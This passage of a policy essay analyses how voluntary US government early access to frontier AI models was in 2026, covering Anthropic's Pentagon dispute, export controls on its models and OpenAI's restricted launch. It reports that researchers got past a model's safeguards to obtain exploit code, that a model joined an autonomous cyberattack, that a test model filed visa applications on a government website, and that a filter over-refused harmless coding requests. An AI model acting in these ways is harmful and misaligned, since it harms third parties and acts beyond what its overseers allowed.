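| xAI | May 2026 | July 2025: Pentagon award, up to $200 million | May 2026: signs with CAISI after the award |
| Microsoft | May 2026 | December 2022: share of the same cloud contract | May 2026: signs with CAISI, more than three years after the contract |
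| Meta | None by 24 June 2026 | September 2025: agencies may use its free Llama models | June 2026: the White House presses it to sign |

Companies evidently did not need an access agreement to win a large contract. Microsoft and Google had been selling to the Pentagon for years, and the cloud contract they share with Amazon and Oracle, worth up to $9 billion in total, predates every agreement on testing frontier models. xAI won its award in the same month that it released Grok 4 without a safety report, and its case fits least well with the idea that contracts reward openness about safety.

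Access agreements and defence contracts are loosely correlated. All five developers that had signed with CAISI by May 2026 had sold to the Pentagon. Meta had no comparable defence contract in the table, and it had no access agreement when Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, reported that the White House was pressing it to submit its models. But agencies want to buy from the companies with the best models, and those models are also the most worth testing. That alone would produce the correlation, even if no official had ever connected contracts with access.

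The dates are also consistent with contracts having influenced access. By May 2026 Google and xAI had Pentagon business to protect, so refusing another department's request might have seemed unwise. This is a reasonable guess, but the White House's interest in closer oversight at the time could explain the timing equally well.

The federal release of GPT-5.6 looks at first like a clearer case of favour. Kelley (2026) reported on 4 August, in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, that agencies could use the models through ChatGPT Enterprise, which has FedRAMP authorisation. One of the models had taken part in an autonomous cyberattack only weeks earlier, so a critic could easily conclude that OpenAI's standing in Washington had spared the company the consequences.

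FedRAMP, however, mainly checks how well a cloud service protects government data, and does not assess whether a model might attack someone else's computers. The approval was therefore not an endorsement of the model's behaviour, nor is it evidence that OpenAI got anything in return for early access. But it shows that a developer can keep its federal customers after a serious safety incident. Anthropic lost some federal customers that year for a different reason.

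### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic had done more than most developers to earn government favour through its 2024 access agreement and its work on nuclear safeguards. It signed its $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) bases its account of the dispute on the appeals court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security customers, but its contracts still banned using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department, which the administration calls the Department of War, to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. This conflicted with Anthropic's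 bans, which could cover lawful uses.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. It argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights, while Hegseth and Trump accused it of endangering American lives (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

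In response, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a significant supply-chain risk, and the company found out by email the next day. On 6 March the department's chief information officer gave staff at most 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. That order threatened much more of the company's business than its sales to the Pentagon, because Amazon and Google, which sell Claude through their cloud services, are military contractors.

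Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws, and the courts disagreed. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the designations as "unlawful retaliation". Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that Lin did not consider the company's products a meaningful threat to national security. Lin also blocked the president's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She concluded that officials had wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

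On 25 September an appeals court panel in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The act lets departments exclude risky suppliers. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might redesign Claude to stop it doing work the department considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority also took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model could shut down mid-operation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, did not think the law counted a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk.

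Henderson seems to have the stronger argument. A saboteur hides what a product will do, whereas Anthropic had written its limits into the contract. The Pentagon's practical worry is still reasonable, since a commander needs to know that software will work when it matters. But the department could have addressed this by ending the contract and buying from someone else, without a label that would also affect Anthropic's part in other companies' defence work.

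Under the two rulings, the Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and may forbid contractors to use it in defence work. ABC News reported that Lin's ruling remained in effect after the September decision. The president's ban therefore does not stop civilian agencies from buying Claude, and contractors can use it in their non-defence work.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and had excused Hegseth from giving the company the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably take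 the case because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

#### Why early access did not protect it

Early access gave Anthropic so little protection partly because the tester and the customer belong to different departments. CAISI's staff in the Commerce Department may have thought highly of Anthropic, but that gave Hegseth no reason to accept its contract terms.

Testing by CAISI could not have settled the disagreement, because it shows only how a model behaves at the time of the test. The Pentagon was worried about what Anthropic might make a later version refuse to do, and about who should decide which military uses are acceptable.

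The president's favour was also unreliable. According to RUSI, Trump said after a G7 meeting in June that Anthropic was no longer a national-security threat. But the Pentagon's label stayed in place, and Hegseth publicly celebrated when the appeals court upheld it three months later.

One case can't show that access never wins favour. Anthropic might have fared even worse without it, and access might help a company that isn't openly fighting its customer. RUSI observed that OpenAI, Google and others had stayed largely quiet and pursued their own deals with the security agencies. OpenAI is the most useful comparison because it signed its access agreement on the same day as Anthropic. Its newest models went on sale to federal agencies weeks after one of them had helped to attack another company. Both developers had given access for equally long, so the difference in how the government treated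 them can be explained by the quarrel over contract terms but not by access.

### How much the business is worth

The money looked much more important when Anthropic signed its Pentagon contract than it does now. The company's revenue in the first half of 2025 was $1.16 billion, according to *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026). The contract's $200 million ceiling equalled about 17% of that, but a ceiling is only the most that the government may spend. If the Pentagon had spent all of it evenly over two years, the payments would have added about 4% to Anthropic's revenue at its early-2025 level. That would make the Pentagon a valuable customer, but a company would not reorganise itself to keep that revenue.

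A year later Anthropic's half-yearly revenue had grown to $16.3 billion. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company then took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is about $185 million a day, so the $200 million Pentagon contract was worth little more than one day's sales. For Google, the same amount was less than 0.1 per cent of its parent company's 2024 revenue of about $350 billion. xAI was a much smaller business and may have cared more about the money, but it was among the last to give the American government formal access.

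In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year's use of their products for $1. Since that price brings in almost no revenue, the companies may want officials to get used to their products, or hope for bigger contracts later, perhaps including some for the custom classified models in OpenAI's submission. The contracts signed so far therefore understate what developers hope to earn, though nobody outside the companies knows by how much.

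Even so, contracts alone are a poor reason to give early access. Suppose a $200 million contract would bring a profit of $60 million, and early access raised a developer's chance of winning it by five percentage points. Access would then be worth $3 million. If testing delayed a launch by one day, and the delay cost a company of Anthropic's present size 2% of a day's sales, the loss would be $3.7 million. To justify early access by contracts alone, a developer would need to expect a larger contract or a bigger effect on its odds.

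A developer close to Washington can also lose business abroad. After the export restrictions of June 2026, Fortune (2026) relayed a warning that foreign customers might move to models made in their own countries, although Europe had no real alternative yet. RUSI expected privileged American access to strengthen the European push for home-grown AI. A developer that sells worldwide has to weigh such losses against what it gains from its standing with the US government.

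Official disfavour can cost a company far more than a lost contract. Anthropic says the Pentagon's designation cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters. Anthropic is suing, so it has an interest in naming a large figure, and its revenue grew quickly anyway. But even $2 billion would be ten times the ceiling of the contract it lost. The company told investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay or forgo purchases or demand extra contractual protection, as Nolan reported. Government contractors often warn investors about their relations with officials (The News International, *Anthropic warns government pressure could hurt customer ties ahead of IPO*, 2026), but few have received a designation like this one.

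On the same assumptions as before, $2 billion in lost sales would reduce profit by $600 million. If early access made such treatment five percentage points less likely, it would be worth $30 million to the developer, ten times its value in helping to win the contract. Developers therefore have a much stronger commercial reason to give early access to avoid losing business than to gain it. This would motivate a developer only if it believed that access offered some protection, and Anthropic's experience since February 2026 gives it little reason to believe that.

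## How voluntary the access is

Two developers can sign the same early-access agreement without being equally free to end it. One that hopes to win business can stop whenever the rewards no longer seem worth the effort, while one that fears losing business can stop only if it is prepared to accept the punishment. The White House described American testing as voluntary in the summer of 2026. Whether that was accurate depends on what a developer could expect if it refused.

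### Offers and threats

The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a test for telling offers from threats in his 1969 essay "Coercion". It compares what will happen to someone who refuses a proposal with a baseline, the normal and expected course of events if nobody had made the proposal. The proposal is an offer if refusing leaves the person no worse off than the baseline and accepting leaves them better off. It is a threat if refusing leaves them worse off. "Show us your model and we'll speed up your security clearance" is therefore an offer, as long as a company that refuses still gets its clearance in the usual time, while "Show us your model or we'll delay your clearance" is a threat.

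The baseline is hard to choose. Suppose clearances used to take six months, but officials have let the wait grow to eighteen. They now promise a six-month clearance to any developer that shares its models. This is an offer if the baseline is the eighteen months that companies have come to expect, but a threat to keep them waiting if it is the six months they could fairly ask for.

Nozick noted that "expected" can mean what people predict or what morality requires. In his example, an owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. The proposal is an offer if the baseline is the beating the slave predicts, but a threat if the baseline is the treatment the owner owes him. Nozick suggested using whichever baseline the recipient would prefer, which makes the proposal a threat.

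Philosophers still disagree about which baseline separates a threat from an offer. If the baseline is the treatment people expect, a government can turn its threats into offers by treating companies badly for long enough. A moral baseline avoids that problem, but then nobody can say whether a proposal was coercive without first settling what the government was entitled to do, which is disputed in AI. Someone who thinks no company has a right to sell a tool for breaking into computers until officials have examined it will not think that demanding an examination takes anything away from the company.

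Until June 2026, the expected baseline was that an American developer could launch a model when it liked, whether or not a government had tested it. A fair baseline is harder to state, but a reasonable version is that a developer may launch unless the government shows, under known rules, that the model is too dangerous.

A threat can also be implicit. Suppose that delaying a launch on request would cost a developer $10 million, and an order taking the model off the market would cost it $60 million. Complying is then cheaper if the developer thinks refusing carries more than a one in six chance of such an order. Before any such order has been issued, the developer might put the chance at 2%, which makes the expected cost of refusing $1.2 million. If officials then issue one against a rival that refused, and the developer raises its estimate to 30%, the expected cost rises to $18 million. Complying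 is now cheaper, even though no official has threatened the developer and no law has changed.

### Executive Order 14409

In May 2026 the White House was considering a much firmer arrangement than voluntary access. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) cited a New York Times report that an executive order might give the government a formal role in vetting every new model. Some officials wanted the government to see models first without the power to block them. According to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, an earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, but the White House dropped it in May after weeks of internal conflict.

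The order Trump signed on 2 June appeared in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to set up a secret benchmark for cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which a model would become a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, decides which models exceed the threshold, after consulting other officials.

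The second was a voluntary framework. A developer could ask whether its model was covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The developer and the government would choose those partners together. Officials would have to protect the developer's secrets and intellectual property.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as a period before public release. It sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model before the public does. A developer that gave the government a full month and then gave partners another month would launch two months after handing the model over. Because the threshold is classified, a developer may also have to ask whether its model is covered, which reveals that it has a model worth examining.

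Section 3(c) disclaims any intention to create compulsory licensing. This stops officials from relying on section 3 as their authority to require a licence, but they can still use powers that Congress gave them elsewhere, which section 5 preserves. Section 5 also denies anyone a right to enforce the order in court. Section 3(c) therefore didn't protect Anthropic when the Commerce Department demanded a licence from the company under export law ten days later.

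On its own, the order is voluntary, because it does not penalize developers for refusing. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, treats it as a continuation of the voluntary commitments of 2023, with the focus shifted to cybersecurity and national security. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps in coverage if major developers declined to take part, which they could do only under a voluntary scheme.

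Developers had little to gain from the text of the order, though. The Congressional Research Service thought those that joined might get closer cooperation with the security agencies, but also more probing questions about how they build and train their models. Choosing partners jointly was also a concession by the companies, which had been choosing them alone. If developers were keen to join, they probably had other reasons.

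The companies were friendly towards the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, published on 30 June 2026, describes ten weeks of close work with officials on the approach behind the order, which would mean that the work began in April. OpenAI wrote four days earlier that it was helping the administration develop the order's framework. Both statements came after the government had shown what it could do to a developer, and Anthropic published its statement on the day the government lifted the restrictions on its models. Their friendliness is therefore weak evidence of how voluntary the access is. Anthropic's account of its work before the order is more credible, because officials at five or more agencies could have contradicted it.

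### The directive against Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks, under a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), American officials, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

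Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick, the commerce secretary, at 5:21 on Friday afternoon. The letter required it to get a licence before exporting Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 or letting any foreign national use them, even inside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported that breaking the terms would bring financial and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched both models off for everybody. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the licence requirement the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

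The government had learned that researchers at Amazon, a major supplier of computing to Anthropic, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The model had identified flaws in some software and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gave a more alarming account, in which Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more powerful model.

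Anthropic replied that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and rivals' products. That claim serves the company's interests, but it is specific enough for outsiders to check on models already on sale. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the research and told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed the action had a factual basis. Anthropic also wrote that researchers at CAISI, which is part of the department that sent the letter, considered the company's safeguards extraordinarily strong.

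The events leading up to the letter are the best evidence of coercion in the American record. An administration official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, which prompted the letter. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. It isn't known whether anyone warned Amodei of the consequences of refusing. If nobody did, the government punished Anthropic without first threatening it, though the directive still served as a warning to every other developer.

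The directive plainly left Anthropic worse off than a developer could have predicted. Whether it left Anthropic worse off than was fair is harder to judge, because the company does not claim a right to sell a model however dangerous it is. Anthropic wrote that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process grounded in technical facts. It objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only orally. If the Amazon finding had been as serious as officials feared, asking for a pause first would have been considerate. But officials gave the company nothing it could properly answer, so they treated it unfairly even if governments should be able to stop launches.

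Anthropic had already given access when it refused to pause or withdraw a model. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the export controls are an implicit threat to all future frontier models, and that a programme is voluntary "in name only" when the administration punishes companies for not complying with its requests. The argument is persuasive about requests to delay or limit a launch. It applies less directly to early access, because no official is known to have punished a developer for keeping a model from government testers.

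Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence. It did not require the company to hand over anything for testing, but a company that needs a licence has a strong reason to show the licensing office whatever it asks to see. RUSI made a similar point when it called the directive a reminder that governments can also command what companies offer voluntarily.

#### The terms of the return

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Four days later, it lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. By then, Anthropic had made several promises about security, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

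Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but refused more harmless coding requests. It also promised the government expanded early access to any model that materially advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards. Anthropic's engineers would work alongside the government's evaluators, and officials would see the company's reports on attackers before publication. The company would set up joint research teams and reserve computing power for government tests.

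Anthropic presented these promises as a mixture of existing work and its own new proposals. Much of that is probably true, since it had been giving the American institute access for nearly two years. But it made the new promises while its two best models were off the market and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove thought the risk that the government could switch off Anthropic's models at any time would remain a concern for the share sale.

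Anthropic had volunteered its earlier access, but the additions it promised on 30 June were not voluntary, because officials were asking for concessions in return for lifting controls they had imposed themselves. The terms look like an offer when compared with Anthropic's position on 13 June, since lifting the controls was then a benefit. Its position on 8 June, before it bore that burden, is the better baseline. Otherwise a government could take something away from a company, return it in exchange for concessions, and call the exchange voluntary.

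### OpenAI's limited launch

While the controls on Anthropic were still in force, ONCD and the White House science office asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small set of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* described this as the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before launch. Two days before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke to Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

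OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June. Altman called it "bad news" and wrote that the company had been planning an open launch. AsiaOne reported that about 20 customers got the model and that the administration had approved them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". This wording leaves unclear whether OpenAI asked permission to serve these customers or just told officials who they were, which would be a much smaller concession.

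Quartz (2026) reported that CAISI evaluated the model and that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer CAISI's questions. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. Quartz noted that the restricted rollout went further than the June order, which asked companies only to let agencies check powerful models before release. OpenAI complied before the process was in place, since the agencies were not due to finish the order's framework until 1 August.

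No law required any of this. Officials sent OpenAI no directive, and there is no public record of an explicit threat. A source told Axios that the government had stepped in because GPT-5.6 was about as capable as Mythos, and denied that the administration had suddenly become more heavy-handed. That explanation is unlikely to have reassured OpenAI, because the government had taken Mythos off the market two weeks earlier.

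OpenAI's own explanation is more revealing than the official one. OpenAI said it accepted the limited launch because it believed this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". It would not have needed such a path if it had thought it could safely launch to everyone that day, so it evidently expected that refusing would delay the model for longer or cause some other trouble. It may have feared a directive, or just a long quarrel with officials whose help it wanted on other things. Either way, both of its options were worse than the launch it had planned, and it chose the one it thought less bad.

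OpenAI seems to have given early access willingly but accepted the limited launch under pressure. According to Axios' source, the company had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic lost its models, and had let the White House preview what GPT-5.6 could do. OpenAI had also proposed compulsory CAISI testing for the whole industry that month.

That also explains why OpenAI's statements seem to shift from welcome to complaint. The company liked the order's idea of a predictable review, but it objected to "this kind of government access process" becoming the long-term default, because that would keep the best tools from users, businesses, network defenders, and partners abroad. Altman wrote in a memo to staff that he had told the government this was not the company's preferred approach for the long term. These complaints are about officials limiting who can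 use a finished product, so OpenAI could make them and still welcome testing.

Investors saw the restrictions as a real burden. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called them "hugely bearish", and Axios explained that government-controlled delays could lower AI companies' valuations. Developers were unlikely to accept such a burden out of goodwill.

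### Who approves the partners

In mid-July CNBC reported that the government would have to explicitly approve the organisations that Anthropic and OpenAI allow to use their most powerful cybersecurity models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. Until then, Anthropic had chosen the members of Project Glasswing itself, and OpenAI had chosen those of a similar programme called Daybreak. CNBC relied on two people familiar with the matter, one of whom said approval would run through Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House had launched that week.

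A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies' participation was voluntary. The two accounts may be compatible, because approving a list of partners differs from approving a release. But if only approved partners can use a model, the distinction makes little difference to a hospital that isn't on the list.

The June order provides little legal basis for the veto that CNBC's sources described. It called for a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes, in voluntary collaboration with industry, but gave the clearinghouse no say over a developer's customers. A separate provision refers to developers collaborating with the government to select trusted partners, which could mean anything from a friendly discussion to a veto. If CNBC's sources were right, officials were reading it as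 a veto within seven weeks.

A developer that ignored such a veto would break no known rule, but it would have to assume the Commerce Department might send it a letter like the one Anthropic received. By the predictive baseline that is a threat, since the companies chose their own partners until June. The fair baseline gives the government a better case. Some public say in who gets a powerful hacking tool is reasonable, and nobody elected Anthropic to make that choice. But an excluded organisation can't tell why it was left out or whom to ask. Representative Lori Trahan, who had co-written the House draft on frontier AI, made a similar complaint about the GPT-5.6 launch, describing a process with "no law" and "no oversight" in which political appointees decided who was included.

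Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies agreed to the finished framework at a White House meeting on 4 August, and that the administration kept the framework private. It is hard to tell from their agreement how free they were to refuse, because any developer that stayed away would have been the only one, less than two months after the directive.

### From a voluntary accord to a demand

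On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four layers of control the companies accepted: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team to check that monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and oversight by a committee of the board. The accord creates no new legal requirement, though Trump told reporters it was morally binding. None of the layers involves showing a model to the government, so a company could fully comply without ever giving early access.

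Ten days later the government's tone changed, after Anthropic told it that a model the company was testing had filed 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, 19 of them in August. None went any further. The leaders of the White House's new Super Intelligence Task Force responded that every AI company must immediately disclose such incidents and repair the harm, calling this "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) noted that the approach had until then been voluntary "at least in name", and that the statement did not explain how the government would enforce the demand or penalise a company that ignored it. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called the demand a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the developers.

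The leaders called the duty a national security obligation but cited no law that creates it. They mentioned a memorandum of understanding with the frontier companies, apparently the accord. If so, they were treating a voluntary document as the source of a duty within two weeks. California law already requires large developers to report some incidents, but the federal demand covered all companies and any incident involving their models.

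Companies had reason to worry about a penalty even though none was named. The task force's co-chairs include the head of the Federal Trade Commission and a Pentagon undersecretary. Anthropic was already facing an inquiry from the commission, and had been in a lawsuit since the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. By the predictive baseline, the demand was therefore a threat. But it is hard to call the demand unfair, because a company whose model has sent a department false visa applications ought to tell the department anyway. Demanding that it do so takes away nothing it had a right to keep.

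The demand concerned incident reports, so early access remained legally voluntary, but that could change. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle fast-moving AI. It has asked the president's science advisers for a report on risks including control of models and developers' accountability, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*.

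### Where the word "volunteer" fits

The earlier American agreements can be judged by what happened to the companies that did not sign them. Google, Microsoft and xAI all had Pentagon contracts before they signed with CAISI, so not signing earlier had left them no worse off by either baseline. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore signed voluntarily in the ordinary sense, whatever they hoped to gain.

Access is also voluntary in Britain. In 2024 several developers failed to provide models that the prime minister thought they had promised, and they faced no penalty. Britain has kept asking for access since then, but it can do little to a company that refuses. The US government has put pressure on developers over British access, asking them in 2026 to hold models back.

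| Developer and period | What the government wanted | Legal duty to comply | Does "volunteer" fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All developers, British testing since 2023 | Access to new models | None | Yes |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2024 to early 2026 | Access to major new models | None | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | A testing agreement | None | Mostly |
| Anthropic, 12 to 30 June 2026 | No use of two models by foreign nationals | Yes, under export controls | No |
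| Anthropic, additions promised on 30 June 2026 | Deeper access and more staff time | None known | Barely |
| OpenAI, testing of GPT-5.6 | Access before launch | None | Yes |
| OpenAI, limited launch of GPT-5.6 | Delay for most customers | None | Barely |
| Meta, June to August 2026 | A testing agreement, then the framework | None | Doubtful |

It is harder to say how voluntary the decision was for the three companies that signed in May 2026. They signed a day after reports that the White House might make testing compulsory, and may have hoped to prevent that by signing. But governments are entitled to consider a general rule for the whole industry, and this one would have applied to signers and non-signers alike, so the pressure was milder than a letter to one company. Anthropic was in a weaker position that spring than the other developers, because it had already lost the Pentagon's favour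 and another quarrel would have been especially damaging.

Meta joined the framework in August, after the White House pressed it in June to sign a testing agreement. Meta had a recent example in Anthropic of what could happen to a company that refused a request.

The directive of 12 June therefore changed what "voluntary" meant for developers that had not changed their conduct. OpenAI may show CAISI its next model for the same reasons as in 2024, but it can no longer assume that it could refuse without consequences. A developer could test this by declining a request and launching anyway. If it faced no consequences, the American arrangements could again be called voluntary, but the public record contains no such case since June.

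## Home-state favouritism and the choice of governments

American pressure on developers can also affect what other governments see. In 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers, and European officials spent months seeking a model that American companies already had. Both episodes look like home-state favouritism, which means preferring the government of a developer's own country when no relevant difference between governments justifies it. But giving the home government access first doesn't prove favouritism, because governments differ in ways that would matter to an impartial developer.

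### Five reasons to choose one government over another

A developer might start with the government that has the most legal power over it, or the one whose testers are most likely to find flaws. It might also consider how securely a government would handle the access, since an unreleased model without safeguards is useful to spies and criminals. The size of a country's market could matter if officials there influence sales. A developer might also avoid giving access to a regulator that could use what it learns against the company.

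A government's legal power over a developer can make early access more or less likely, depending on what the government can punish. A developer has reason to give officials access if they can punish it for refusing, but not if they can punish it only for what they find.

| Explanation | Order it predicts | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power | United States, EU, Britain | The US controls exports and the EU can fine developers, but Britain has no comparable AI law |
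| Testing skill | Britain and the United States, then the EU | UK AISI is well funded and American agencies have secret knowledge, while the EU is still building its capacity |
| Security of handling | The United States and Britain, then the EU | Both countries have intelligence services that can advise testers on protecting secrets |
| Market size | United States, EU, Britain | The EU has more than six times Britain's population |
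| Avoiding regulators | Britain ahead of the EU's AI Office and the US Commerce Department | UK AISI cannot fine a developer or stop its sales |

### Britain's head start

Most frontier developers are American, and even London-based Google DeepMind has an American parent. Britain also has less legal power over developers than the EU, and a smaller market. Even so, UK AISI was testing unreleased models by 2024, although several companies had not provided everything Britain expected.

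Britain's lead over the EU was clearest in April 2026, when Anthropic let only a small group use Mythos Preview, the first of its Mythos models, because it had decided the model was too good at hacking for a public launch. Most of the group were American companies and agencies, but UK AISI could also test the model, according to Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. The institute also tested Mythos 5 before its launch in June (Quartz, 2026).

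UK AISI's skill is the most convincing explanation for its early access. Bloomberg describes it as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, and the institute's testers had already found weaknesses in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards. Its lack of regulatory power probably also helped. It is impossible to tell from Britain's case which mattered more, because UK AISI has both qualities and either would appeal to a developer.

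### The American request of September 2026

On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without giving it to UK AISI first. Business Matters' *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026), which relayed a Financial Times story, reported that only American organisations had vetted the model and that Anthropic had never bypassed the institute before. Anthropic said that only American organisations could use the model for now, and that it was working with the US government to extend access in the US and abroad. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute still collaborated closely with Anthropic, but its reply didn't explain the omission. Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) described fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers.

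UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out on 3 September and which OpenAI rates as having a "critical" level of cyber capability. It isn't clear whether the institute had the model before the launch, but British testers could get access to a powerful American model at about the time Anthropic was holding one back.

A possible explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that ONCD had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, attributed the account to a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic appeared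 to have complied so far.

By then both companies had launched more models. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that UK AISI would not get to test them.

The date of ONCD's request isn't public, so it is unclear whether the request explains what happened to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic mentioned coordinating with the government, which suggests that officials were already involved in decisions about foreign access. If ONCD made its request before September, either American agencies had finished with Astra before the British tested it, or OpenAI had more freedom than Anthropic.

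#### "Because they're American companies"

The administration official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. The official also said the United States should go first "because they're American companies", and that this had been the policy with every new frontier model.

Security is a good reason for some delay. If a model can break into widely used software, officials will want to protect their own networks before more people learn how to do it. But British testers would endanger those networks only if they leaked something or lost control of the model. They might also find flaws that American testers missed, which would help secure American systems. Because CAISI's budget is much smaller than UK AISI's, the request meant giving up a lot of help.

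The White House could make such a request because the companies are American, but that doesn't mean the British should wait. Under the Bletchley statement, home governments would have a role in testing but would also work with other governments, as the American and British institutes had been doing since 2024.

How much the request hurt Britain depends on the length of the American review. Suppose a developer has a model ready for testing 30 days before launch. If the Americans take 10 days, the British still have 20. If the Americans take all 30, British testers get the model on the same day as everyone else, too late to give hospitals or banks advance warning.

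#### The reported reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again give Britain early access. A Reuters report in the Straits Times described this as a softer stance on international safety work. Neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies immediately answered Reuters' questions. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) presents the change as a big win for Britain, but it also relies on the Telegraph and so does not independently confirm the reversal.

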